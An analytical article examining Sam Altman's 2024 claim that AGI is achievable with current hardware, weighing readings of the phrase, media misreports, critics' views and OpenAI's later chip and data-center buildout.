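# Sam Altman's 2024 claim that AGI is achievable with current hardware

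## What Altman was asked and what he answered, 31 October 2024

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 31 October 2024, he and four colleagues held an "Ask me anything" session (AMA) on the discussion site Reddit, where they chose which of the users' written questions to answer. One user asked, "Is AGI achievable with known hardware or will it take something entirely different?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. Altman replied, "we believe it is achievable with current hardware". He did not explain what he counted as current hardware, and the claim can be nearly trivial or quite startling depending on what he meant.

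The fullest transcription is Martin's *redditで開催されたOpenAIのAMAの回答まとめ*, a Japanese blog post that reproduces about sixty answered questions, most with the English originals. Shopifreaks' *Highlights from OpenAI’s Ask Me Anything on Reddit* (2024), published four days after the session, gives the same question and reply word for word. Neowin's *Sam Altman and OpenAI executives outline future plans in Reddit AMA* changes the user's wording to "currently known hardware", which is slightly closer to Altman's "current" than the original. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 won’t be coming in 2025, according to Sam Altman* adds only a capital letter and a full stop to the reply, but it also attributes a colleague's remark about 2025 to Altman. These differences have little effect on the hardware answer, but they are a reason to rely on the transcriptions that name each speaker.

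### AGI and AI chips in October 2024

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system has to act largely by itself and do better than people, not just as well, at most of what they get paid for. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A program that beat nearly everyone in written exams but could not hold down a job might meet the looser definition but would fail the charter's. Altman did not say which he had in mind. The charter's definition is the better yardstick because the charter is a formal commitment and one can at least imagine checking whether a system meets it. The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which reports that OpenAI has since published principles with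 less emphasis on AGI.

The hardware in question is the AI chip. A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is mostly a huge collection of numbers, and running it largely means multiplying big tables of them together (matrix multiplication). To multiply two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns each, a computer calculates *n*² results, each the sum of *n* products. No result depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units can work on many of them at once. Graphics processors, or GPUs, already had this design for drawing images, which is why, as Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, explains, they suit AI so well. *AI Chips*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, describes such specialised chips as fast and efficient at AI calculations but less so at other kinds.

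In October 2024 the standard AI chip was the H100, made by Nvidia, the dominant maker. Nvidia rates it at one petaflop (a million billion operations a second) for matrix multiplication in a fairly precise number format. With coarser 8-bit numbers, its rated speed is about twice that, 1,979 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this figure as a unit for comparing other chips. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation (a generation is one major redesign of a maker's chips). OpenAI also had the first DGX H200, a Hopper system that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, delivered in person (VentureBeat, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang personally delivers first DGX H200 to OpenAI*).

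The next generation, Blackwell, was just arriving. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had received its first Blackwell machines, each with eight GPUs, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Receives First Batch of NVIDIA DGX B200 Supercomputers* (2024). Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing, had the GB200, which joins two Blackwell GPUs to a CPU. Epoch AI rates each of those GPUs as equivalent to about two and a half H100s. But these were early samples. heise online's *Microsoft and OpenAI show the first Nvidia Blackwell systems* put the start of series production between November 2024 and the end of January 2025. Three weeks after the AMA, demand for Hopper was still driving Nvidia's growth, according to Parvini's report on the company's results, *Nvidia beats earnings expectations as investors eye demand for Blackwell AI chips* (2024). So on 31 October, "current hardware" meant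 Hopper, which was already in data centers, and Blackwell, which was only starting to arrive.

### The other answers

Altman's colleagues in the session were Kevin Weil, the chief product officer; Mark Chen, who ran research; Srinivas Narayanan, who ran engineering; and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. OpenAI's newest kind of model was o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had not yet released the full o1. *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes a user's summary in which the company promises it "soon".

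Another user followed up on the hardware question by asking whether known neural network architectures were enough for AGI or whether it needed fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Chen replied, "Does it count if the architecture breakthrough is proposed by an existing LLM?" (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of system behind ChatGPT.) His reply may have been a joke, a way to avoid the question, or a hint that OpenAI expected its models to help with the research. He did not say that known architectures were enough, so Altman's confidence about hardware came without a similar assurance about software.

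When the executives discussed compute, the industry's word for computing power, they mostly complained. A user asked why GPT-5 was taking so long, and Altman answered that the models had become complex and that OpenAI faced "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" in dividing up its compute. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while* focused on that answer, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO* connected it with press reports that the company was struggling to find enough machines to train and run its models. Weil answered "GPUs!" when someone asked what ChatGPT would get for its birthday, and he gave the need to "scale compute" as one of several reasons for the delay of Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

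OpenAI did not expect its need for computing power to fall. A user asked whether o1 meant smaller models that think for longer, which would shift compute from training (making a model) to inference (running it to produce answers). Weil said OpenAI would both improve its base models and use more inference compute. Narayanan added that the cost of inference had fallen roughly tenfold in a year. A fixed stock of chips can therefore do more each year, though some of such a fall can come from smaller models or cheaper chips rather than better use of the same chips.

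Nobody answered the questions about timing. One post asked about the senior staff who had been leaving OpenAI, then asked, "How close are we to AGI?" Narayanan answered only the first part. A longer post asked Altman for his vision of AI, and AGI in particular, over the next five years, and asked Pachocki for the biggest remaining barriers to AGI. Narayanan replied to that one too, but about the voice feature. Martin records no answer from Pachocki to any question.

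When a user asked how AI would affect people who start companies, Altman was enthusiastic but said a tenfold gain in a founder's productivity was "still far in the future". That is an odd view for someone who thinks AGI is near. Under the charter's definition, a founder with an AGI would have a worker better than a human at most paid tasks, so a tenfold gain would seem modest. Perhaps Altman meant three or four years by "far", since people in his business use such words loosely. Even so, this was the closest he came in the session to saying when AI would transform work, and it suggests he did not expect that soon.

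Two other answers seem to point the other way. Asked for the next breakthrough, Altman named agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only replying. Asked for "a bold prediction for 2025", he wrote "saturate all the benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and it is saturated when the best models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them. This was an aggressive forecast about capability with a date attached, but it concerned only performance on tests. Most benchmarks of the period consisted of set questions with known answers, so a model could in principle saturate them and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

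### Three readings of "current hardware"

Tangermann objected in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is “Achievable With Current Hardware”* that the claim was "a fairly empty statement" without a clarification of "current hardware". The objection is fair, but the phrase has few enough possible meanings to list.

At its broadest, "current hardware" means chips of the type in use in 2024, including later versions, in any number. A stricter reading limits it to 2024-generation chips, such as the H100 and GB200, but still in any number. The narrowest reading limits it to the computers OpenAI already had running that October.

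*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, puts the company's compute for 2024 at 0.6 gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI converts that to about 384,000 H100 equivalents at the end of the year, with a 90% range of 276,000 to 485,000. A second method, based on OpenAI's spending on rented computers, gives 506,000, with wider error bars. The October figure was presumably somewhat lower, because the fleet was growing fast.

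Each narrower reading implies the broader ones. If the installed machines were enough for AGI, then 2024-generation chips were enough, and so was the known kind of hardware. The reverse does not hold, so evidence for the broad claim does not show that OpenAI already had the machines it needed.

The question is the best guide to what Altman meant. The user offered him two options, "known hardware" and "something entirely different", and he picked the first, which suggests that he meant known kinds of hardware rather than the machines already installed. If he had meant only the installed machines, another hall of H100s identical to the ones OpenAI was already renting would have to be "something entirely different", and people don't use the phrase that way. The middle reading has a milder form of the same problem, since it would make Nvidia's next routine redesign "something entirely different".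 In a similarly worded follow-up to Chen, another user asked whether *known* architectures would do or whether AGI needed fundamental breakthroughs, so at least one other person in the thread took the subject to be kinds of technology and not quantities of it.

The compute shortage also makes it unlikely that the executives were announcing they had enough chips for AGI. A lack of chips, among other things, had kept them from launching a video generator on time. A company with too few machines for all its products could still have enough for one project, though, if it dropped the rest. Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* called it ironic that Altman had reportedly wanted $7 trillion for 36 chip plants and additional data centers. On the broadest reading, the two positions are consistent, because he could think both that existing types of chip are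 good enough and that the world needs vastly more of them.

Altman wrote "current" where the user had written "known", which counts against the reading that he meant the known kind of hardware. In ordinary speech, current hardware is what is on sale now, which favours 2024-generation chips, and he may have meant that. But this was one of sixteen answers by him in Martin's transcription, typed in lower case during a session of an hour and a half, so it seems unwise to rely much on his choice of adjective. The known kind of hardware is the most likely reading, 2024-generation chips are a possible one, and the installed machines are much less likely.

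The sentence does not contain a date on any reading. "Achievable" means that AGI is possible with current hardware, which could be true even if nobody builds it for decades. Wccftech's *OpenAI’s CEO Sam Altman Predicts AGI Could Appear Within Five Years* linked a five-year timeline to the AMA, but "five years" appears in Martin's transcription only in the user's question that Altman did not answer. The transcription is incomplete, since it lacks an answer about open-source models that Neowin reported. Still, a date for AGI from OpenAI's chief executive would have been major news, and neither Neowin nor the summary on OpenAI's forum includes one.

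If making an AGI takes much more computation than the installed machines can do in a year, they were not enough in any useful sense. At their rated peak speed, 384,000 H100s perform about 7.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 2.4 × 10²⁸ in a year if they never stop and do no other work, such as running ChatGPT. Real training runs well below peak speed. A first AGI that needed ten times 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations would be strong evidence that Altman was wrong about the installed machines, though not proof, because a method that needs less computation might follow.

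The claim about 2024-generation chips is harder to refute because it doesn't specify how many chips. If AGI first appears on a later chip that does the work of ten H100s, somebody with ten times as many H100s could do the same arithmetic, though they would use more electricity and spend more money. The claim fails only if the later chips have something that more H100s can't make up for, such as enough memory on each chip or fast enough links between chips, or if nobody could power that many H100s.

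To refute the claim about the known kind of hardware, someone would have to show that AGI needs a machine that works on another principle, such as a quantum computer, or that no number of ordinary chips people could build and run would be enough. The absence of AGI in 2025 or 2035 would not refute the claim, because the missing piece might be software. Altman had made no claim about software, and Chen had answered with a question.

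## How a remark about chips was read as a forecast, and what sceptics replied

Altman's answer in the Reddit AMA contained no date, but by the end of November 2024 several outlets had reported that he predicted AGI for 2025. That forecast came mostly from an interview released eight days after the AMA. Press reports of the AMA had already made his claim slightly less precise.

TechRadar's headline about the session replaced "AGI" with "superintelligence", which usually means AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything. Neither the Reddit user nor Altman had mentioned superintelligence in the hardware exchange. Five weeks earlier, however, Altman had written in an essay on his own site that it might be possible "in a few thousand days", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. A reader who took the Reddit answer to be about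 superintelligence could combine the two statements and conclude that the hardware was ready and the date was set.

Tangermann also discussed the essay and the hardware answer in one article, but he distinguished the two terms, called the number of days "hilariously vague" and quoted Altman's caveat that it "may take longer". The date isn't very close, since two thousand days after the essay is March 2030 and four thousand is September 2035.

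### The interviews of November 2024

Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to run, released its interview with him, *How To Build The Future*, on 8 November. Near the end, Y Combinator's president, Garry Tan, asked, "What are you excited about in 2025? What's to come?" Altman said AGI, and that he was excited for that. He then asked himself the question again and answered that he was excited to have a child, more than he had ever been for anything.

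The same day, a user of X posted that Altman "says AGI is coming in 2025", and Futurism embedded the post in its article *Sam Altman Says the Main Thing He's Excited About Next Year*. In that article, Al-Sibai described Altman as "almost flippant" in suggesting that AGI would arrive the following year. Cheung (2024) wrote that "the race to AGI just got a deadline" in *Sam Altman predicts AGI by 2025*, a newsletter of 11 November. Two weeks later, Robb (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us* that Altman expected AI to match human intelligence within a year.

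This reading has some basis, because Tan had asked what was to come as well as what excited Altman, so "AGI" could have been an answer about the events of 2025. But it fits badly with Altman's earlier statements in the interview that OpenAI basically knew what to do, that building an AGI would "still take a huge amount of work", that there were "known unknowns" and that "it'll take a while". People who expect to finish a job within fourteen months don't usually talk like that. When Tan brought up the essay, Altman spoke of progress continuing for another three, six or nine years. My best guess is that he gave a reflex answer, perhaps half joking, and then his real one. The machine transcripts put a question mark after "AGI", which may be weak support for this.

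Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* and Cheung both quoted Altman as calling the path to AGI "basically clear", but that phrase is in neither transcript. He said "we basically know what to go do" and, a little later, "our research path is fairly clear". Somebody seems to have merged the two and left out the huge amount of work in between. Both outlets added that only engineering remained. Altman came close to that view but was more tentative. He had expected that AI able to make discoveries would need "some medium sized or larger new ideas", but a few demonstrations had since convinced him that people could get a lot of innovation out of existing models. In one, a start-up used o1 to improve the shape of a wing until it could fly.

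Tom's Guide wrote in its article that AGI "could be achieved" in 2025, a weaker claim than its headline. A reader compared the two in the site's forum thread, *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025*, and complained of clickbait.

Altman did make a longer-range forecast that month. A few days before the Y Combinator interview came out, he told Harry Stebbings, host of the podcast *20VC*, that in five years people would be saying "man, the AGI moment came and went", according to Al-Sibai. That puts AGI before about November 2029, which allows for 2025 but gives no reason to expect it then.

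He also told Stebbings that society would have changed "surprisingly little" by that time. This is hard to reconcile with the charter's definition of AGI, unless employers are very slow to adopt the technology. Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* reported similar remarks from another interview, in which he said AGI would come sooner than most people think but would still be a long way from superintelligence. So his timeline may have appeared to shorten partly because he was using a less demanding definition of AGI.

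In January 2025, amid rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman told his followers to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). The critic Gary Marcus answered the 2025 forecast in *AGI isn't coming in 2025*, pointing out that GPT-5 was late and that a well-informed source expected GPT-4.5 first. The delay is decent evidence against AGI arriving that year, but it has little bearing on whether current chips are good enough.

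### Altman's motives and Musk's cars

Tangermann did address the chips, complaining that "current hardware" was undefined. He also argued that the claim served Altman's interests, because much of OpenAI's valuation depended on the promise of AGI. Windows Central noted that the company had just raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of more than $157 billion. One of the investors was Nvidia, which sells the hardware in question.

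Altman's motive doesn't make his claim false, but he gave no argument for it in the AMA, so it is reasonable to discount his word. The motive also fits the reading that no new kind of machine is necessary better than the reading that the company already has enough machines. A company that wants billions for more machines gains little by announcing that it has enough, but if no new kind is necessary, investors can expect their money to buy progress.

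Tangermann also compared Altman with Elon Musk. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware to drive themselves. (Tangermann places the promise "well over a decade ago", which is too early.) Tesla removed such statements from its website in August 2024, he reported, and that October Musk admitted that even newer hardware might not be enough. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought its "Full Self-Driving" software.

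Musk's promise was about the computers already installed in Tesla's cars. Each car has one computer, which has to react in a fraction of a second, and its owner can't add more, whereas OpenAI can rent more chips. Tesla's failure is therefore a good reason to doubt the narrowest reading of Altman's claim, but a much weaker reason to doubt the broadest.

The comparison still holds in one respect, however Altman's remark is read. Musk declared the hardware sufficient before anybody had written the software it was supposed to run, so he could not know how much computing that software would need. Altman was in the same position with AGI.

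### The $7 trillion plan

The $7 trillion chip plan, which Windows Central found ironic, looks less odd if current chips can run AGI but serving many people would take far more of them. Suppose, using made-up round numbers, that one copy of an AGI needs ten H100s. OpenAI's roughly 384,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 could then run 38,400 copies, so AGI would be achievable on that hardware. Giving a hundred million people a copy each would take a billion H100s, about 2,600 times as many, and making them would require many new factories.

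The plan is evidence against the narrower readings of what Altman meant, because it would make little sense to spend trillions on plants to make H100s in 2030. If a new chip generation comes every 18 to 24 months, a plant that opens after five years will be making chips two or three generations newer than those of 2024.

Windows Central's objection is stronger if the $7 trillion is the price of building the first AGI rather than of supplying the world with it. That sum is about a quarter of what the American economy produced in 2024, and a project of that size would be hard to call "achievable". The reported plan doesn't make clear which of the two Altman was pricing, though dozens of plants look more like preparation for mass use than for a single experiment.

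### Suleyman's two to five generations

The most specific disagreement came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business. In December 2024, Patel, the host of The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, asked him whether he agreed with Altman that AGI was possible on current hardware (*Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web*). Suleyman asked what that meant, and Patel suggested "within one or two generations of what we have now". Suleyman replied that he didn't think it could be done on GB200s, but that it would be plausible "in the next two to five generations".

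He put a generation at 18 to 24 months. Counting from December 2024, that gives these dates:

| Generations | At 18 months each | At 24 months each |
|---|---|---|
| Two | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| Three | June 2029 | December 2030 |
| Four | December 2030 | December 2032 |
| Five | June 2032 | December 2034 |

Suleyman's own estimate was "within the next five to seven years", or the end of 2029 to the end of 2031, with ten years as a possibility. He mentioned two years only to say that he didn't want to call AGI by then highly probable. Patel summed up the range as two to ten years, although two generations take at least three years at Suleyman's pace. Suleyman answered that the uncertainty was so high that any categorical declaration felt "ungrounded". Windows Central later wrote in its headline that he "predicts AGI within 7 years".

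The Verge's *Microsoft's AI boss and Sam Altman disagree on what it takes* presented the exchange as a clash, which is only partly right. Patel's definition of "current" included chips up to two generations ahead, and Suleyman's range began at two generations, so the two overlap. On the broadest reading of Altman's claim, he and Suleyman do not disagree, because Suleyman expected later versions of the same kind of chip to be enough. They differ only if Altman meant 2024-generation chips or machines already installed.

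Even there, Suleyman didn't explain what a GB200 lacks. Elsewhere in the interview he called a model's size, measured by the computation behind it, "by far the overriding predictor" of its performance, and said each tenfold increase required an enormous piece of infrastructure. If computation is what's missing, more GB200s could supply it at a higher price, and he gave no reason why they couldn't.

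His definition of AGI was also demanding because it included physical labor, and he said much of his scepticism came from the difficulty of robotics. The definition accounts for only part of the disagreement, because he estimated that even AI that could do most knowledge work was five to ten years away.

Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, also had an interest in the question. Patel raised reports that OpenAI could leave its deal with Microsoft once it declared AGI. That gave Altman a reason to say AGI was near and Microsoft a reason to prefer that it wasn't. Anyone who discounts Altman's optimism for this reason should also discount Suleyman's caution.

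### Doubts about the method

Many researchers doubted that existing techniques would lead to AGI on any chip. Fortune (2025) reported on these doubts in March 2025, with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as a leading example. He argued that making large language models bigger would not produce human-level AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, had surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI.

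Reports from November 2024 gave this view some support. Cheung's newsletter said that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved less on GPT-4 than earlier generations had on their predecessors. It also said that two OpenAI researchers, Noam Brown and Clive Chan, had replied that reasoning models such as o1 offered a new way to use computation to improve a model's abilities.

LeCun and the 76% could be right and Altman's claim could still be true, since AI researchers test most new software ideas on GPUs. But their doubt weakens Altman's grounds for confidence. Without knowing the method, nobody can tell how much computation it needs, so it is hard to say that any given stock of machines is enough.

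Some experts consulted by Techopedia challenged the hardware claim more directly. They thought AGI would require neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips that imitate how nerve cells signal to each other. If they were right, Altman was wrong even on the broadest reading of his claim. But ordinary chips can simulate this signalling, though more slowly and with more electricity, so neuromorphic chips might make AGI more efficient without being necessary for it.

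### The "reversal" of June 2025

In June 2025 Altman said on his brother Jack's podcast that current computers "were designed for a world without AI". The newsletter NextWave AI called this "a stunning reversal" by a man who had once believed that AI could thrive on existing hardware.

Altman was talking about the devices people use. Windows Central reported the quotation alongside OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of io, former Apple designer Jony Ive's device start-up, and Altman's next sentence was about what "you want out of hardware and software". The Reddit question was about the machines that run the AI. When someone uses ChatGPT on a phone, the model runs on AI chips in a data center. Altman could therefore want to replace the phone and still think the data center's chips were good enough for AGI.

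## The chips and data centers OpenAI has used since

OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Friar. (A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt.) During 2025, OpenAI announced deals for many times that amount, but most of the capacity in those deals did not exist yet.

### Gigawatts announced and gigawatts running

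On 21 January 2025, less than three months after the AMA, OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a venture that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centers for OpenAI. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI promised to start deploying $100 billion immediately and called the project "critical on the path" to AGI. This counts against the narrowest reading of Altman's remark, that OpenAI already had enough machines for AGI. The evidence is weak, though, because any company announcing a $500 billion project would have reason to call it critical.

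The first site was in Abilene, Texas. Oracle, which supplies the computing there, began delivering racks of GB200s in June 2025, and OpenAI reported the next month that it was running early training and inference on them. The campus was planned at about 1.2 gigawatts. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand it. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI business, as the largest AI data center in operation, with 946 megawatts of power for the computers alone. No OpenAI site had therefore reached a gigawatt by that measure.

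In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced three large chip agreements. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to supply at least 10 gigawatts of systems and to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed them. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to supply 6 gigawatts. Broadcom agreed to help build 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design itself. The companies expected deliveries under all three agreements to begin in the second half of 2026. The agreements total 26 gigawatts, almost fourteen times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Many of these gigawatts are also counted in the data center deals, because the chips need buildings to house them.

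The Nvidia letter was not binding. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion, and Huang said soon afterwards that the company would probably not invest the full $100 billion.

OpenAI's announcements kept growing. CalcSnippets' *OpenAI’s 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story* summarises an April 2026 update in which OpenAI said it had already passed its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, and had added more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days. It must have been counting contracts, because 3 gigawatts is more than everything it was running four months earlier. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reports a 3.2-gigawatt project in Georgia, announced in July. The $30 billion price is about $9 billion a gigawatt, while Stargate's $500 billion for 10 gigawatts is $50 billion a gigawatt, so the Georgia figure probably leaves out most of the chips. In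 August, OpenAI leased a campus that is meant to be several times larger than everything else it had running, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

A campus that Vantage Data Centers is building in Shackelford County, Texas, gives a better idea of how a contract becomes a working data center. The site will have its own gas plant. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way* that the plant's first permit covered 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs. In November 2026 the state replaced it with a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts. Construction was well underway by then, but the permit only allows the power company to install the engines. The governor-elect had said during her campaign that she would pause data center permits until the state had new rules.

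Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported after the November elections that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027 because several winning candidates favored restrictions. Another campus is under construction in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s in the last quarter of 2028, thirteen times OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2024.

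### Which chips trained and ran the models

OpenAI has so far built its main models on much more familiar machines than these plans might suggest. Nvidia says OpenAI trained and deployed GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on systems that included Hopper GPUs and the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell GPUs so that they work almost as one. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first that Nvidia described as trained and served entirely on those racks. Nvidia says GPT-5.5 also runs on them, and CalcSnippets reports that OpenAI trained it on GB200s in Abilene.

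GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI said the training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas Stargate site (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Huang identified them as Grace Blackwell chips in 72-GPU racks. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* took him to mean 100,000 racks, which would be 7.2 million GPUs, far more than OpenAI had. But the same article quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", so the figure refers to GPUs, not racks. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) confirms that the model's fastest mode is also served on Blackwell.

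| Model | Training chips | Serving chips | 2024-generation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Hopper and GB200 | Hopper and GB200 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | GB200 | GB200 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | GB200 | GB200 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Grace Blackwell | Blackwell (Ultrafast mode) | Yes, if GB200 |

The last row is uncertain because "Grace Blackwell" covers both the original version and the GB300, an improved Blackwell that shipped in 2025. A strict reader could exclude the GB300 from the 2024 generation, but it is an upgrade of the same design, with more memory.

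Nvidia has an obvious interest in advertising its own part in these models and leaving out its rivals'. The most unusual machine that OpenAI has used for a released model comes from a rival, Cerebras. In February 2026 OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller and faster programming model, on Cerebras chips, each about the size of a dinner plate. Cerebras had announced the chip in March 2024. It keeps its memory next to its calculating units to save time moving data, but it is still a digital chip that multiplies matrices. OpenAI is not known to have used any hardware that works on another principle, such as a quantum computer or a neuromorphic chip.

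OpenAI's biggest training run, for Astra, came almost two years after the AMA but used less raw arithmetic per second than the company's whole fleet could perform at the end of 2024. Astra's 100,000 GB200 GPUs equal 250,000 H100s at Epoch AI's rate of two and a half H100s per GPU. Nvidia reports that GB200 racks trained the largest model in an industry speed test three times as fast as Hopper, which would raise the total to 300,000 H100s. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 was equivalent to roughly 384,000. The company could not simply have used that whole fleet to train one model, because the chips were spread over many buildings and busy running ChatGPT.

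### A leading training run on H100s

OpenAI has not published how many operations it took to train Astra. By contrast, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of its rival Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, this figure covers both the initial training on text and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets scored.

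How long would 2024 chips need for that? An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. Real training runs lose much of this while chips wait for data or for each other, so suppose they achieve 40%:

- 100,000 H100s × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A hundred thousand H100s, about a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024, could therefore have done the arithmetic for most of the 2026 Claude models in a month each.

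The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may include the best models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, noted that Anthropic's statement is consistent with the larger Mythos and Fable models exceeding 10²⁶, and used 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5.0. The same 100,000 H100s would need 87 days to train a model of that size. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, had earlier speculated that Mythos took around 10²⁷, which would take those chips 289 days. That is slow, but a company with 300,000 H100s in one place could finish in just over three months.

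Astra may be in this range too. If its 100,000 GPUs ran for three months at 40% of their rated speed, they would have completed about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same number of H100s about 225 days. The three months are a guess, but the run would have to have been several times longer for H100s to be clearly impractical.

These sums are good evidence that 2024-generation chips could have trained the models of 2026, but weaker evidence about the machines OpenAI had in October 2024.

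The 10²⁶ figure covers making the finished model but not the experiments that taught researchers how to make it, which can cost far more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research and development, and that only a small part went to the final training runs of the models it released. Researchers in 2024 also lacked the methods of 2026. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had dominated recent growth in capabilities, while compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

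The chips must also have enough memory to hold the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), stored at one byte each, needs thirteen H100s just to hold it. Training takes several times more memory, and the chips must constantly pass data to one another. A count of operations ignores these requirements, apart from whatever the 40% allows for. It also leaves out inference compute, which is substantial for a reasoning model that works on one problem for hours.

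Finally, Claude is Anthropic's model, not OpenAI's, and Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. If so, OpenAI probably needed more operations for comparable results. The one clear figure OpenAI has reported is 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model that it released in August 2025 for anyone to download. That is 21 hours of work for 100,000 H100s.

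### Whether such chips are enough for AGI

AGI may need much more computing power than training today's models does. One way to guess how much is to look at the human brain, the only known general intelligence. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy, compares several methods of estimating the brain's computing power.

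The most direct method is to count signals. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. If imitating the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, a computer would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be needed.

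His central figure is the rated speed of one H100. The top of the signal-counting range would take a hundred H100s, and 10²¹ would take a million, which is more than OpenAI had in 2024 but fewer than Epoch AI expects in New Mexico. The range is too wide to be a good guide to how many chips to buy, but even its pessimistic end could be reached with ordinary chips in large numbers, which supports the broadest reading of Altman's claim.

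Memory looks like a tighter limit than speed. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, though one chip could in theory do the arithmetic fast enough. The estimate also covers only running a mind, not the learning that forms it. A person who learns for thirty years at 10¹⁵ operations a second uses about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Claude figure. But much of the brain's design had already evolved, and nobody knows how to write software that learns as efficiently.

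Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks such estimates ignore the physical side of computing. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 post, he argued that moving data to where a chip needs it takes more and more resources relative to the arithmetic. By his account, GPU performance for the price stopped improving much around 2018. Later gains came from one-time changes, such as calculating with shorter, less precise numbers, and a number can't get much shorter than four bits. Each equal improvement in a model's abilities also takes exponentially more resources. He expected scaling to have only a year or two left before its costs exceeded its benefits.

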